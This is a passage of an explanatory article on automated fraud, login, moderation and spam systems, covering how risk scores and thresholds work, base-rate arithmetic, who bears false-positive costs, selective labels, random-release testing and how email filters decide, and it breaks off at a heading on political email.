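# Automated security and fraud systems that make consequential decisions about people

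## What these systems decide about people

Companies and public bodies use automated security and fraud systems to look for harmful messages, logins, payments, accounts and posts, and to act on what they find, mostly before any employee has seen the case. Examples include spam filters, checks that ask for a code when somebody logs in from a new phone, scores that determine whether a card payment goes through, software that banks use to screen customers' transfers, and classifiers that remove posts from social networks. The *operator* is the company or public body that runs the system and acts on its output. The *affected person* is the individual whose mail, account, money or speech the system acts on. Often this person is not the operator's customer. For example, somebody who sends an email has no contract with the recipient's mail provider, and a shopper has usually never dealt with the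 company that scores the card payment.

### From signal to action

These tools share little technology, but they follow the same steps. A rule or a statistical model turns signals into a risk score, and a threshold turns the score into an action. The operator may then tell the affected person, who may appeal, and the outcome may go back into the model to improve later scores.

Stripe, an American company that processes payments for online shops, scores card payments in real time using hundreds of risk factors and data from businesses across its network, according to its guide for merchants, *Transaction risk prevention*. Worldline, another payment processor, says its signals include the buyer's location, the internet address, the bank number on the card, and the presence of a proxy, a relay that hides where a connection comes from. Login checks work in much the same way. Microsoft's *Risk-based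 access policies* describes a system that organisations use to protect their users' accounts by analysing hundreds of signals during each sign-in. Its warning signs include leaked passwords, unfamiliar sign-in details and "impossible travel", meaning two logins from places too far apart for the time between them. Few of these signals prove anything alone, and a traveller with a new laptop and a privacy tool can trigger several at once.

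A *risk score* is a number that estimates how likely a person, payment, login or message is to be harmful. Worldline's scores run from 0.01 to 100, and a score of 10 means a 10 per cent chance that the payment is fraudulent. Stripe's run from 0 to 99 and indicate a level of risk, so a score of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance of fraud. Purchases can also be blocked regardless of their score. When a merchant refunds a payment through Stripe and marks it as fraudulent, the buyer's email address and card go on a block list, which can stop later purchases.

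The *threshold* is the score at which the system acts. Stripe labels a payment elevated risk from a score of 65 and high risk from 75, and it blocks high-risk payments by default. Merchants can change the blocking threshold, as Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains, so one merchant may accept a card that another blocks with the same score.

Financial institutions rarely rely on a single threshold, notes Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, a study of when a fraud team has enough evidence to let a model act alone. Deng's model has two thresholds, a low one, λL, and a high one, λH. For a payment with score S, the operator

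- approves it if S ≤ λL,
- sends it to a human analyst if λL < S < λH,
- blocks it if S ≥ λH.

With a wider middle band, human analysts review more people's cases, which costs more money. Stripe allows elevated-risk payments by default, and only some of its plans give merchants a queue for reviewing them.

Appeals vary more than any other step in the process. Microsoft's users can often clear themselves immediately by proving who they are. A buyer wrongly blocked by Stripe depends on the merchant, who can put the buyer on an allow list. This does not retry the failed payment, but it stops Stripe from blocking the same card or email address in future. On social networks, an appeal may achieve nothing. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the American digital-rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) report that researchers who follow Arabic-language moderation think the paths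 to remedy have almost collapsed.

Feedback, the last link, is often late and incomplete. Deng points out that the true outcome of a payment often arrives late, through an investigation, a dispute or a chargeback (a forced refund through the card's bank), and that the operator's own decisions affect which outcomes anybody sees. An honest payment that the operator blocked doesn't produce the kind of complaint that follows a fraudulent payment that went through. Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments, partly to measure how often its models flag harmless ones.

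### From an extra check to a police report

An extra login check is one of the milder measures. An organisation can set Microsoft's system to require a second proof of identity when the risk of a sign-in is medium or high. A user who provides it can continue without an administrator's help, but must have registered a suitable method, such as a phone, beforehand. For someone who has just lost that phone, the check amounts to an account lockout.

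A message sent to the spam folder still exists, but the recipient may never look there, and the sender usually hears nothing. A declined payment is embarrassing and sometimes worse, though many buyers can use another card. An account freeze is more serious because it withholds money or income the person was counting on. In November 2026, the developer Ed Andersen wrote that his Google payments account froze after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone, and that the freeze cut off his advertising income and his YouTube channel's revenue (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*).

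A permanent ban can take away years of records. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a catalogue of AI harms built from social media commentary, reports that wrongly banned users have lost digital assets, paid subscriptions, conversation histories and access to platforms they need for work. Social media complaints are good evidence that these losses occur, but they aren't a reliable measure of how often.

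In the most serious cases, the operator reports the person to the authorities. In the United States, online services send reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which helps law enforcement. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *CyberTipline Report*. Some of these came from the public, and the total is not the number of people suspected. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, 1.1 million reports from Amazon AI Services contained no actionable information.

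A decision is *consequential* when it affects a person's income, money, records, reputation or dealings with the police. The name of the action is a poor guide to whether it is consequential. An email filter does little harm when it hides a newsletter, but the same filter can hide a job offer or a court notice. The operator sees an email with a score and rarely knows what depends on that email.

### Two errors and who pays for them

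A *false positive* is a harmless person or item that the system treats as harmful. For example, an employer's interview invitation might land in an applicant's spam folder. The applicant loses a chance at the job and the employer loses a candidate, but the mail provider loses nothing and probably never learns of the error.

A *false negative* is a harmful person or item that the system lets through. For example, a message that imitates the applicant's bank reaches the inbox, the applicant types a password into a fake page, and a thief empties the account. The victim suffers the distress and inconvenience, but others often share the financial loss. According to UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banking, banks in the United Kingdom refund almost all victims of unauthorised fraud, in which a thief uses somebody's card or account without permission. Victims of authorised push payment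 fraud, in which a criminal talks the customer into sending the money, recover a smaller share. They lost £576.4 million in 2025 and got £354.3 million back from their banks. For online card payments, Stripe's terms make the merchant responsible for any payment it accepts that later proves fraudulent.

Banks and merchants can usually put a figure on the fraud they miss, but they hear about a wrongly blocked customer only if the customer complains. This gives them a reason to block too much, although a shop also has a reason not to, since it loses a sale whenever it turns away an honest buyer.

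When the suspected harm is child abuse, both kinds of error are grave. A missed case hurts a victim, and false positives swamp investigators with bogus leads, as The Washington Times (2026) observed in its coverage of the Amazon reports. A false report can also put an innocent person under suspicion of child abuse.

### Four forms of silence

A *silent decision* is an action the operator takes without notice, without a usable reason, or without a working way to contest it. A decision can be silent in four ways.

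**Some people are never notified.** The sender of a filtered email assumes that the recipient chose not to answer. Sometimes filtering also harms people who were not part of the exchange. EFF quotes a 2020 Human Rights Watch warning that when platforms remove extremist material, potential evidence of serious crimes disappears, and nobody can know how much.

**Refusals without a reason.** When Stripe refuses a payment on suspicion of fraud, it instructs merchants to present the refusal as a generic decline, with no further detail. It gives the same instruction for stolen cards, where secrecy is useful because the person holding the card may be the thief, but honest buyers also get no explanation. Stripe suggests that customers contact their card's issuer after a generic decline, but in its own example of a high-risk block, the charge was never sent to the card network, so the bank would probably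 have nothing to tell them.

An operator may send a standard notice that leaves the affected person trying to rebut an accusation that has little to do with the case. For example, Google suspended a developer's account in November 2026 with a notice suggesting that a bot might have created it (Faisal, 2026, *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*).

A suspicious activity report is a confidential report that a bank files with the authorities about a customer's possible crime. In many countries, the law forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report.

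Silence also makes the problem hard to measure from outside. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (Thomas, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough measure. The team, most of them at Google, used language models to find about four million posts from 2021 to 2025 in which people asked for help with digital privacy, safety or security. About 515,000 of these, or 12.6 per cent, concerned bans, suspensions, blocked access, payments wrongly flagged as fraud and similar trouble with platforms. The share rose from a low of 10 per cent to 16 per cent in 2025. The count includes people who deserved their bans and omits those who never learned that a decision had been made about them, so it could be too high or too low.

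### Why operators automate

The same collection contains more than twice as many posts about scams, almost 1.2 million. These systems also protect real people, and any fair account of their errors has to start with the threats operators face.

These decisions are automated partly because there are too many for people to make. Google says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, which no workforce could read. Many decisions also have to be fast, because a shop needs an answer while the buyer waits at the checkout, and a login check is of little use once an intruder is inside. On social networks, automation also spares human moderators some of the horrific material they would otherwise have to watch, often for little pay and with great harm to their mental health. EFF, a persistent critic of automated moderation, accepts this as its main benefit, but notes that the workers who train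 the models face much the same material.

Criminals stole almost £1.3 billion through fraud in the United Kingdom in 2025, according to UK Finance. The foreword to its annual report describes eight people being defrauded every minute, though the report's notes explain that the statistics count cards or accounts, not individuals. Banks prevented a further £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, which UK Finance equates to 70p of every pound that criminals tried to steal that way. The banks supply these figures themselves, and the total for prevented fraud does not include any legitimate payments that the same controls stopped. In the United States, people reported $20.877 billion in losses for 2025 to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), 26 per cent more than the year before, in over a million complaints, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*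 (2026).

Criminals also adapt to the defences. British losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5 per cent in 2025, while losses from payments that victims made themselves rose by 19 per cent. In UK Finance's release, Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, interprets this as a shift from hacking systems to manipulating people. In the United States, IC3 lists $8.6 billion in losses to investment fraud, which relies on such manipulation, compared with $282 million to credit card and cheque fraud.

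This shift makes things harder for honest customers. A login check can confirm that the account holder is at the keyboard, but not that nobody is deceiving them. To stop this kind of fraud, a bank has to question payments that the real customer ordered, so customers can no longer clear a payment just by proving who they are.

A person who never learns of a decision cannot contest it or take it to a regulator, and the operator may not know which of its blocks were wrong. This raises the question of whether laws, courts and the operators' own reviews catch enough of the errors.

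An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and uses tools to carry out a task, such as investigating an alert and disabling an account. In the systems that Stripe and Microsoft describe, merchants and administrators can set the rules and choose among a short list of actions in advance. An agent may choose for itself which signals to look at and what to do about them. This raises a newer question of whether agents change the problem or only make it happen faster.

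## How scores become actions and why errors go uncounted

Most payments, logins and posts are harmless, so a system that searches for the rare exceptions can be right about nearly everybody and still be wrong about most of the people it acts against. The operator decides how many of these errors to accept when it sets the score at which the system acts, but it often doesn't know how many the system makes.

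### Rare harms and false alarms

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the system flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

- base rate = harmful cases ÷ all cases
- false positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases
- precision = harmful cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged

People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. A false positive rate of 0.5 per cent means the system flags 5 in every 1,000 harmless people. The share of its flags that are wrong may be far higher, because it also depends on how many of the people screened are harmful.

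Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 1 in 1,000 is abusive. Its detector flags 95 per cent of the abusive accounts and 0.5 per cent of the innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Innocent | 49,950 | 9,940,050 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 59,450 | 9,940,550 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 9,500 ÷ 59,450, or about 16 per cent, so roughly five out of every six flagged accounts are legitimate. The detector classifies about 99.5 per cent of all accounts correctly, which is less than the roughly 99.9 per cent it would get right by flagging nobody.

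Writing b for the base rate, d for the share of harmful cases that the system catches and f for the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives the general relation:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, precision depends much more on f than on d. If the platform caught the 500 abusers it missed, its precision would rise only from 16 to 17 per cent. If it instead cut the false positive rate from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent, precision would rise to 66 per cent.

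Axelsson brought this argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), and published a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a year later. The fallacy is to ignore how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, with two intrusions that together leave traces in 20 of them. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real.

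Axelsson was worried about the security officer who had to answer the alarms. Research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. An officer who ignores the alarms at least takes no action against people who were wrongly flagged. In a system that blocks accounts automatically, an alarm takes effect whether or not anyone believes it, so the person harmed by a false alarm is the account holder rather than the officer.

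The same arithmetic applies to air travel. European Union law requires authorities to screen air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Even screening that was 99.9 per cent accurate would wrongly flag about 500,000 passengers a year, according to an estimate cited in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and colleagues, 2025). The real accuracy is secret. An official has to check each match before passing it on.

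Payment companies face similar odds. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's article from 2023, puts fraud on the order of 1 in 1,000 payments and says the company wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. In a million payments, that would mean about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 honest buyers turned away. Even if Stripe caught every fraud, only about half of its blocks would be correct. This bound is rough because the article gives only an order of magnitude for the fraud rate. If fraud were 2 in 1,000, up to two-thirds of the blocks could be correct. Readers who see "just 0.1%" are still unlikely to realize that a third or a half of the blocks might be wrong.

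Precision also changes when a detector moves to a new population. In a report on the second half of 2025, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up 4 to 5 per cent of Facebook's daily users. At a base rate of 5 per cent, the detector in the table would have a precision of 91 per cent. An operator that tests a tool where fraud is common and then uses it where fraud is rare should expect a much larger share of its flags to be wrong.

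One partial remedy is to wait for more evidence, as in the waiting-time policies in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*. If the platform acted only after a second, independent signal with the same error rates, it would flag 9,025 abusers and about 250 innocent accounts, and precision would rise to 97 per cent. But it would miss another 475 abusers and give the others more time to do damage. Signals are also seldom independent, since an innocent user's trip abroad can set off several login warnings at once.

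### One set of errors, two percentages

Meta is unusual in publishing an estimate of its own wrong removals. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter. Meta removed less than 1 per cent of this content, and wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of it. More than 90 per cent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was a mistake.

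Both descriptions refer to the same errors. If a network carries 100,000 posts and removes 900, 90 of them wrongly, then it has wrongly removed 0.09 per cent of all posts, and 10 per cent of its removals are wrong. Someone whose post has just been removed needs the second figure, because the first describes the risk to an average post. Neither percentage shows how many posts are wrongly removed. For every 100 billion posts, 0.1 per cent is 100 million, so even a rate well below Meta's ceiling can mean tens of millions of wrong removals in three months.

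To get these figures, Meta has people review samples of removed content again and decide whether it broke the rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may judge the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. This method is sounder than counting successful appeals, which cover only people who learned of a removal and contested it. However, the measure covers most enforcement actions but not all, and the reviewers apply Meta's own policies, so a removal under a bad rule counts as correct.

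A single average can also hide low precision for one type of harm. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook in a quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose that 92 per cent of 300 million spam removals were correct, but only 60 per cent of 5 million removals for violence and incitement. Overall precision would still be 91 per cent. Meta avoids this problem when it counts wrong removals, by estimating precision for each type of harm and then adding up the errors, but its headline percentages do not show the difference between types.

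Averages over time have the same weakness. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 had more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". The summary gives neither the length of that period nor the number of posts affected. If wrong removals doubled for three days, the total for the quarter would rise by only about 3 per cent, even though twice as many people as usual would have wrongly lost a post on those days. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

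An operator can also raise its precision by acting only on the most obvious cases. Social Media Today, a trade publication, raised this objection to Meta's 2025 figures. It argued that Meta made fewer mistakes because it had chosen to remove less, and pointed to a 20 per cent drop in the company's proactive action against bullying and harassment. Meta did report more bullying on Facebook, but attributed the increase largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and labelled samples. The objection is fair as a point about method, because precision counts only false positives and should be reported with a measure of missed harm.

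Meta has since begun replacing older tools and some human review with newer AI models. It says these make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people, while employees complain that they miss nuance, particularly outside English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both could be true, because the models could make fewer mistakes on average and still do worse in some languages.

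These percentages all concern content, and none measures how often Meta bans the wrong person. The company's announcements about accounts tend to give totals. In *Meta Continues Sextortion Crackdown With Enhanced Detection and Law Enforcement Collaboration*, for example, Meta (2026) reported removing over 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, a form of blackmail that uses intimate images. Such totals include any accounts removed by mistake.

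### Where the operator sets the threshold

No threshold eliminates both missed harm and false alarms. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless people, and raising it does the opposite. The standard way to choose a threshold is to compare the damage done by each kind of error.

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, C_fp the cost of a false positive, and C_fn the cost of a false negative. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. The operator is wrong with probability 1 − p if it acts and with probability p if it does nothing.

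- expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_fp
- expected cost of not acting = p × C_fn

The operator should act when acting is cheaper, that is, when (1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn. Solving for p gives the threshold rule:

act when p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose a shop loses $5 in profit when it turns away an honest buyer, and $95 when it accepts a fraudulent payment. The shop does better by blocking any payment whose probability of fraud is above 5 ÷ (5 + 95), or 5 per cent, even though nearly 19 in 20 of the payments just above that threshold are honest. Elkan (2001) gives the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and likewise concludes that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

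In Elkan's example, whether a bank should refuse a payment depends partly on its size. The bank earns 2 per cent on an honest payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing an honest payment costs it $20, because this annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, because this may prevent further fraud. With these values, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 40 per cent, a $100 payment above 15 per cent, and a $1,000 payment above about 4 per cent. The bank therefore needs less suspicion to refuse larger payments, where customers have more at stake. The calculation includes customers' own losses only as the $20 that their annoyance costs the bank.

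Each honest buyer the shop turns away might also lose $200, perhaps because the payment was for a train ticket that costs more the next day. The shop doesn't pay that $200, so its threshold stays at 5 per cent. If the rule counted the loss, a false positive would cost $205, and the threshold would be 205 ÷ (205 + 95), or 68 per cent. When the probability of fraud is between 5 and 68 per cent, the shop gains by blocking the payment, but buyers' losses exceed the shop's gain. At 20 per cent, a block saves the shop an average of $15 and costs the buyer an average of $160.

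Economists call a loss that falls on outsiders an externality. Because of externalities, an operator can harm many innocent people without carelessness or malice, even with an accurate model and a correct formula. Better technology would shrink the problem by pushing more scores towards 0 or 100 per cent, but it wouldn't change the threshold. The threshold would move only if different people bore the losses or the operator had to count different ones. An operator also chooses which losses to count when it sets an AI agent's objective.

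False negatives also harm outsiders, which strengthens the operators' case. If each missed fraud also cost a stranger an unrefunded $300, the full cost of a false negative would be $395, and the threshold would fall from 68 to 34 per cent. For an account that a blackmailer uses against teenagers, the harm to victims could justify acting on quite weak evidence. The calculation has to include the people harmed by both kinds of error, and its result will vary with the type of decision.

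The rule also explains when an operator will pay for human review. Suppose an analyst can settle any case correctly for $2. The shop should then approve payments with a probability of fraud below 2.1 per cent, block those above 60 per cent, and send the rest to the analyst. These are the two thresholds of Deng's model. If a review costs more than $4.75, it is never worthwhile, and the shop goes back to blocking everything above 5 per cent. If the shop also counted the buyer's $200 loss, a review would be worth up to about $65. An operator that ignores outsiders' losses therefore blocks more people and spends less on review.

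Public opinion may not correct this. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about how many innocent travellers a screening system could justifiably flag. The answers implied an acceptable false positive rate of 14.7 per cent for air travel and 9.7 per cent for sea travel. The researchers suggest that Finns' high trust in their authorities may explain these figures, but also question how well people weigh harms to others.

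All of this assumes that p is a real probability. Many scores are not, as Stripe's own scale shows, and some models give badly exaggerated probabilities. Elkan notes that the naive Bayesian classifier, a common type, tends to rank cases correctly but to put their probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Training can distort probabilities further because fraud is so rare that developers often train a model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases. Elkan shows how to correct the output for the true base rate. If fraud is really 1 in 1,000, an output of 95 per cent from such a model corresponds to a probability of less than 2 per cent, and the shop should let the payment through.

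### Errors that leave no record

An operator can check its estimated fraud probabilities only against outcomes, and a blocked payment has no outcome to show whether it was fraudulent. The record looks the same whether the buyer was a thief or a legitimate customer.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the true outcome attached to a past case, and labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which cases get one. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, and judges don't release people at random. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already seem ill, which distorts estimates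 of how well the first test works. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from many other fields, including credit, financial auditing and content moderation.

Some operators can measure their errors more easily than others. Meta can measure its precision because a reviewer can reread a removed post. A blocked payment has no such content to inspect. Whether it was fraudulent depends on who was using the card, and often the only proof is what the real cardholder does later. A banned account falls in between, because its past messages may or may not show whether the ban was correct.

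A company records a wrong block only when somebody complains. If it sets its blocking threshold from its own records, it will therefore tend to underestimate the cost of a false positive (C_fp) and block more people than even its own interests require.

If the operator counts every blocked case as a success, its record becomes misleading as well as incomplete. Stripe advertises $110 billion in fraud blocked in 2025. Nobody can observe how much of a blocked sum was fraudulent, so any such total must either rest on an estimate or treat all blocked payments as fraud. Treating them all as fraud makes precision, the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent, 100 per cent by definition.

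Missing outcomes also make the next model worse. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about Stripe's methods, describes a team that trains a fraud model and blocks every payment with a score above 50. A year later, the team trains a replacement in the same way on newer data, and it performs much worse. Manapat accepts that fraudsters adapt, but attributes the drop to the first model's effect on the newer data. The first model had blocked the clearest examples of fraud, so the data contained no outcomes for them.

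Other operators fill the gap with an earlier system's verdicts. Meituan, a Chinese retail platform, keeps a list of customers it considers abusers of its discounts, about 1.5 per cent of its users. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that some names come from staff investigations, which covered 315 cases and 5,373 people in the second half of 2024. Others come from fraud models already in use, and employees check a sample of those models' results. The team's new model reached a precision of 93.15 per cent. Where such labels come from older models, a high score partly reflects agreement with those models, and a mistake that the sample checks miss can pass to the new model. Many of the people involved are ordinary customers who sometimes join in without knowing the rules, and the platform may restrict their discounts or block their orders.

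Statistical methods can only partly make up for the missing outcomes of blocked cases. A common correction gives extra weight to the approved cases that most resemble the blocked ones. It fails when the operator blocks everything above a fixed score, because then no approved case resembles the blocked ones closely enough. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) warns that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. It proposes filling in some of the missing labels using cases on which experts consistently agree. This helps if the experts are right, but it doesn't correct errors they all share.

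Human decisions add another difficulty, since a judge or a fraud analyst may notice things that never enter the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can then generally obtain only a range of possible answers, unless they accept stronger assumptions. If an operator has blocked 10,000 payments and knows nothing more about them, the number of honest buyers could be anywhere from 0 to 10,000. Methods are improving, and D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, welcomes new ones for high-stakes settings such as criminal justice. But he describes the same obstacle, which is that the available data come from the decision system the researchers want to improve.

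### Letting a random sample through

The most direct remedy is to let some of the suspicious cases go ahead and see what happens. Suppose an operator is about to block 10,000 payments. It instead approves 200 of them, chosen at random, and waits for disputes. If 120 prove harmless, the best estimate is that 60 per cent of the whole group, or about 6,000 payments, were harmless. This estimate is sound because the 200 were chosen at random and so differ from the other 9,800 only by chance.

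A sample of this size has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the true number probably lies between 5,300 and 6,700. The operator would have to release four times as many payments to halve that margin.

The 80 fraudulent payments in the sample cost the shop $7,600, at $95 each, minus $600 in profit on the 120 honest sales. Manapat imagines a risk team that gives its engineers a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud they permit on purpose. He recommends releasing many payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Because the chance of release then varies, so does the number of blocked payments that each released one represents. A payment with a 1 in 5 chance of release counts five times, and one with a 1 in 100 chance counts a hundred times.

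This saves money but can make the estimate unstable. A payment released at odds of 1 in 10,000 counts 10,000 times, and Manapat shows that a single such case can make the measured precision jump when it enters or leaves the 90-day window. Repeated attempts cause another problem. A thief whose card fails may try it ten more times, so ten payments may be one case, and a thief who keeps trying will eventually have a payment released by chance. Manapat's solution is to make one random choice for the whole checkout session and apply it to every attempt.

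Even a well-designed test depends on someone reporting the fraud. Cardholders can take weeks or months to notice a fraudulent charge, and Manapat's example allows 60 days for disputes. If some cardholders never notice, the operator will count those charges as legitimate and overestimate its false positives.

Random release would sometimes be indefensible, as when it means letting suspected child abuse images circulate or giving whoever is trying to log in access to a possibly hijacked account. Operators can instead have specialists examine a random sample of the images. For the logins, they can offer a random group a more thorough identity check and count how many turn out to be the owner. This is slower and misses owners who give up, but it avoids deliberately putting victims at risk to measure errors.

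Even a good estimate may not change what the shop does. In the example, 40 per cent of the payments it would block are fraudulent, far above its threshold of 5 per cent. Approving one of these payments would cost the shop an average of $38 in fraud, while blocking it costs an average of $3 in lost profit. The shop could learn that it turns away 6,000 honest buyers for every 4,000 thieves and still have good reason to keep blocking. If the buyers' own losses were included, each block would cost an average of $123, more than the $38 in fraud it prevents, and the shop should stop. The estimate is therefore most useful to people outside the company, but they seldom see it.

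Published results of random release are hard to find. Manapat explains Stripe's method in detail, but the numbers in the talk are invented for teaching. Stripe's article gives the 0.1 per cent rate of wrongly blocked payments without a sample size, a margin of error or an explanation of how the company measured it. Operators have some reason to keep release rates secret, since a criminal who knew the rate at each score could work out how many attempts to make. But the estimated number of honest people blocked, with its margin of error, would be of little use to a criminal.

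## Spam filters and blocks on internet addresses

A mail provider judges a message partly by who sent it and how other people reacted to that sender's earlier mail, so a harmless email can end up in the spam folder because of other people's actions. Websites that block internet addresses run the same risk on a larger scale, since thousands of strangers may share one address.

### How a mail filter decides

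Anyone can type a false name and address into the "From" line of an email, so filters use three standards to check whether a message really came from the domain it names, such as a bank's. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature that the receiving server can verify. DMARC ties both checks to the visible "From" address and lets the owner say what should happen to mail that fails them. Google's *Email sender guidelines* have set requirements for mail to personal Gmail accounts since 2024. Google checks every sender for SPF and DKIM, and bulk senders for DMARC as well. A message that passes these checks may still be spam, because they only verify where it came from, and a spammer can also register a domain and sign its mail.

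The filter also considers the sender's reputation, meaning the record of its domain and of its server's internet address (IP address). Complaints from recipients damage this record, and so does sending mail to spam traps, which are email addresses that nobody uses for correspondence or to sign up for anything. Mail to a spam trap suggests that the sender bought its mailing list or copied addresses from websites, as Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, explains. Some companies run many such traps and share blocklists of offenders, so a sender on one list can have trouble with several mail providers at once.

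The message's words, links and images matter too, as does the recipient's past behaviour. When a Gmail user moves a message to the spam folder, later mail from that sender generally goes there too, and adding the sender to the user's contacts generally has the opposite effect, according to a letter Google (2022) sent to an American regulator. Users' actions in general also train the filter, so complaints by strangers can affect what a person receives.

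One simple way to combine such clues is to multiply odds. Suppose the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1, which is realistic because roughly half of all email is spam, according to Google's letter. The message contains a phrase eight times as common in spam as in wanted mail, but the sender has a record four times as common in wanted mail as in spam.

odds of spam = 1 × 8 × ¼ = 2, or 2 to 1

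probability of spam = 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 67 per cent

Whether the filter acts at 67 per cent depends on the threshold. If a newly founded charity with no record sent the same message, the factor of ¼ would disappear, and the odds would be 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. A new sender can therefore get a higher spam probability than an established one for the same message. The result is wrong if the two clues are related, for example because reputable shops often use the phrase in their newsletters. Modern filters use far more clues and more complicated models, but they still have to weigh conflicting evidence.

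### Who can notice a lost message

A provider can refuse a message, put it in the spam folder, or accept it and then delete it.

| Outcome | What the sender sees | What the recipient sees |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Usually an error message | Nothing |
| Spam folder | Nothing, as the message seems to have arrived | The message, if the recipient looks |
| Deletion after acceptance | Nothing | Nothing |

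Rejecting a message is often the least harmful option, even though it looks the harshest, because the sender gets an error message and can telephone or try another address. Accepting a message and then deleting it is the worst, because neither the sender nor the recipient has any reason to suspect a problem.

A Florida public utility lost its chance to appeal a court order because its lawyers' spam filter apparently dropped the email containing it, in the Florida District Court of Appeal's *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017). In March 2014, at the end of a dispute over the compulsory purchase of land, a trial court ordered the utility to pay legal fees. The clerk emailed the order to the utility's lawyers two days later, and the clerk's logs showed that their server accepted it without error, according to Midpage's summary of the case. The law firm had set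 its server to drop suspected spam without notice, and the lawyers missed the deadline for an appeal. The fees at stake were as high as $1 million, according to *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity to Appeal*, a warning from LMICK, which insures lawyers.

The utility asked the trial judge to cancel the order and reissue it, which would have restarted the time allowed to appeal. The judge heard from computer experts and refused. The appeals court agreed that the firm's failure was not "excusable neglect", according to the ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure*. *A Spam Story*, a commentary by the law firm Rumberger, reports that the court held the firm negligent in managing its mail system, which it had chosen how to run, and adds that many small and medium-sized firms make similar decisions. The law firm operated the system,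 and its client lost the appeal.

No independent source seems to publish a current figure for the share of wanted mail that spam filters stop. Google says that Gmail stops more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure does not include wanted mail that Gmail stops by mistake. Many published delivery rates come from companies that sell help with email delivery.

Large senders can look for indirect signs that their mail is going to spam, such as a fall in the share of recipients who open it, but somebody who sends a single job application has no such statistics. In early 2018, several advocacy groups noticed such a fall among their Gmail subscribers. The news organisation The Markup (2020) examined data from three of the groups and from the petition site Change.org, and found that Gmail open rates had dropped by at least 47 per cent relative to those of other subscribers.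 This doesn't prove that the mail went to spam, because people also open fewer messages when a provider moves them to a less prominent part of the inbox. On 30 September 2025, Google retired the dashboards that showed senders the reputation of their domains and addresses, although senders can still see how often users report their mail as spam (Gurley, 2025, *Goodbye reputation charts*).

### The dispute over political email

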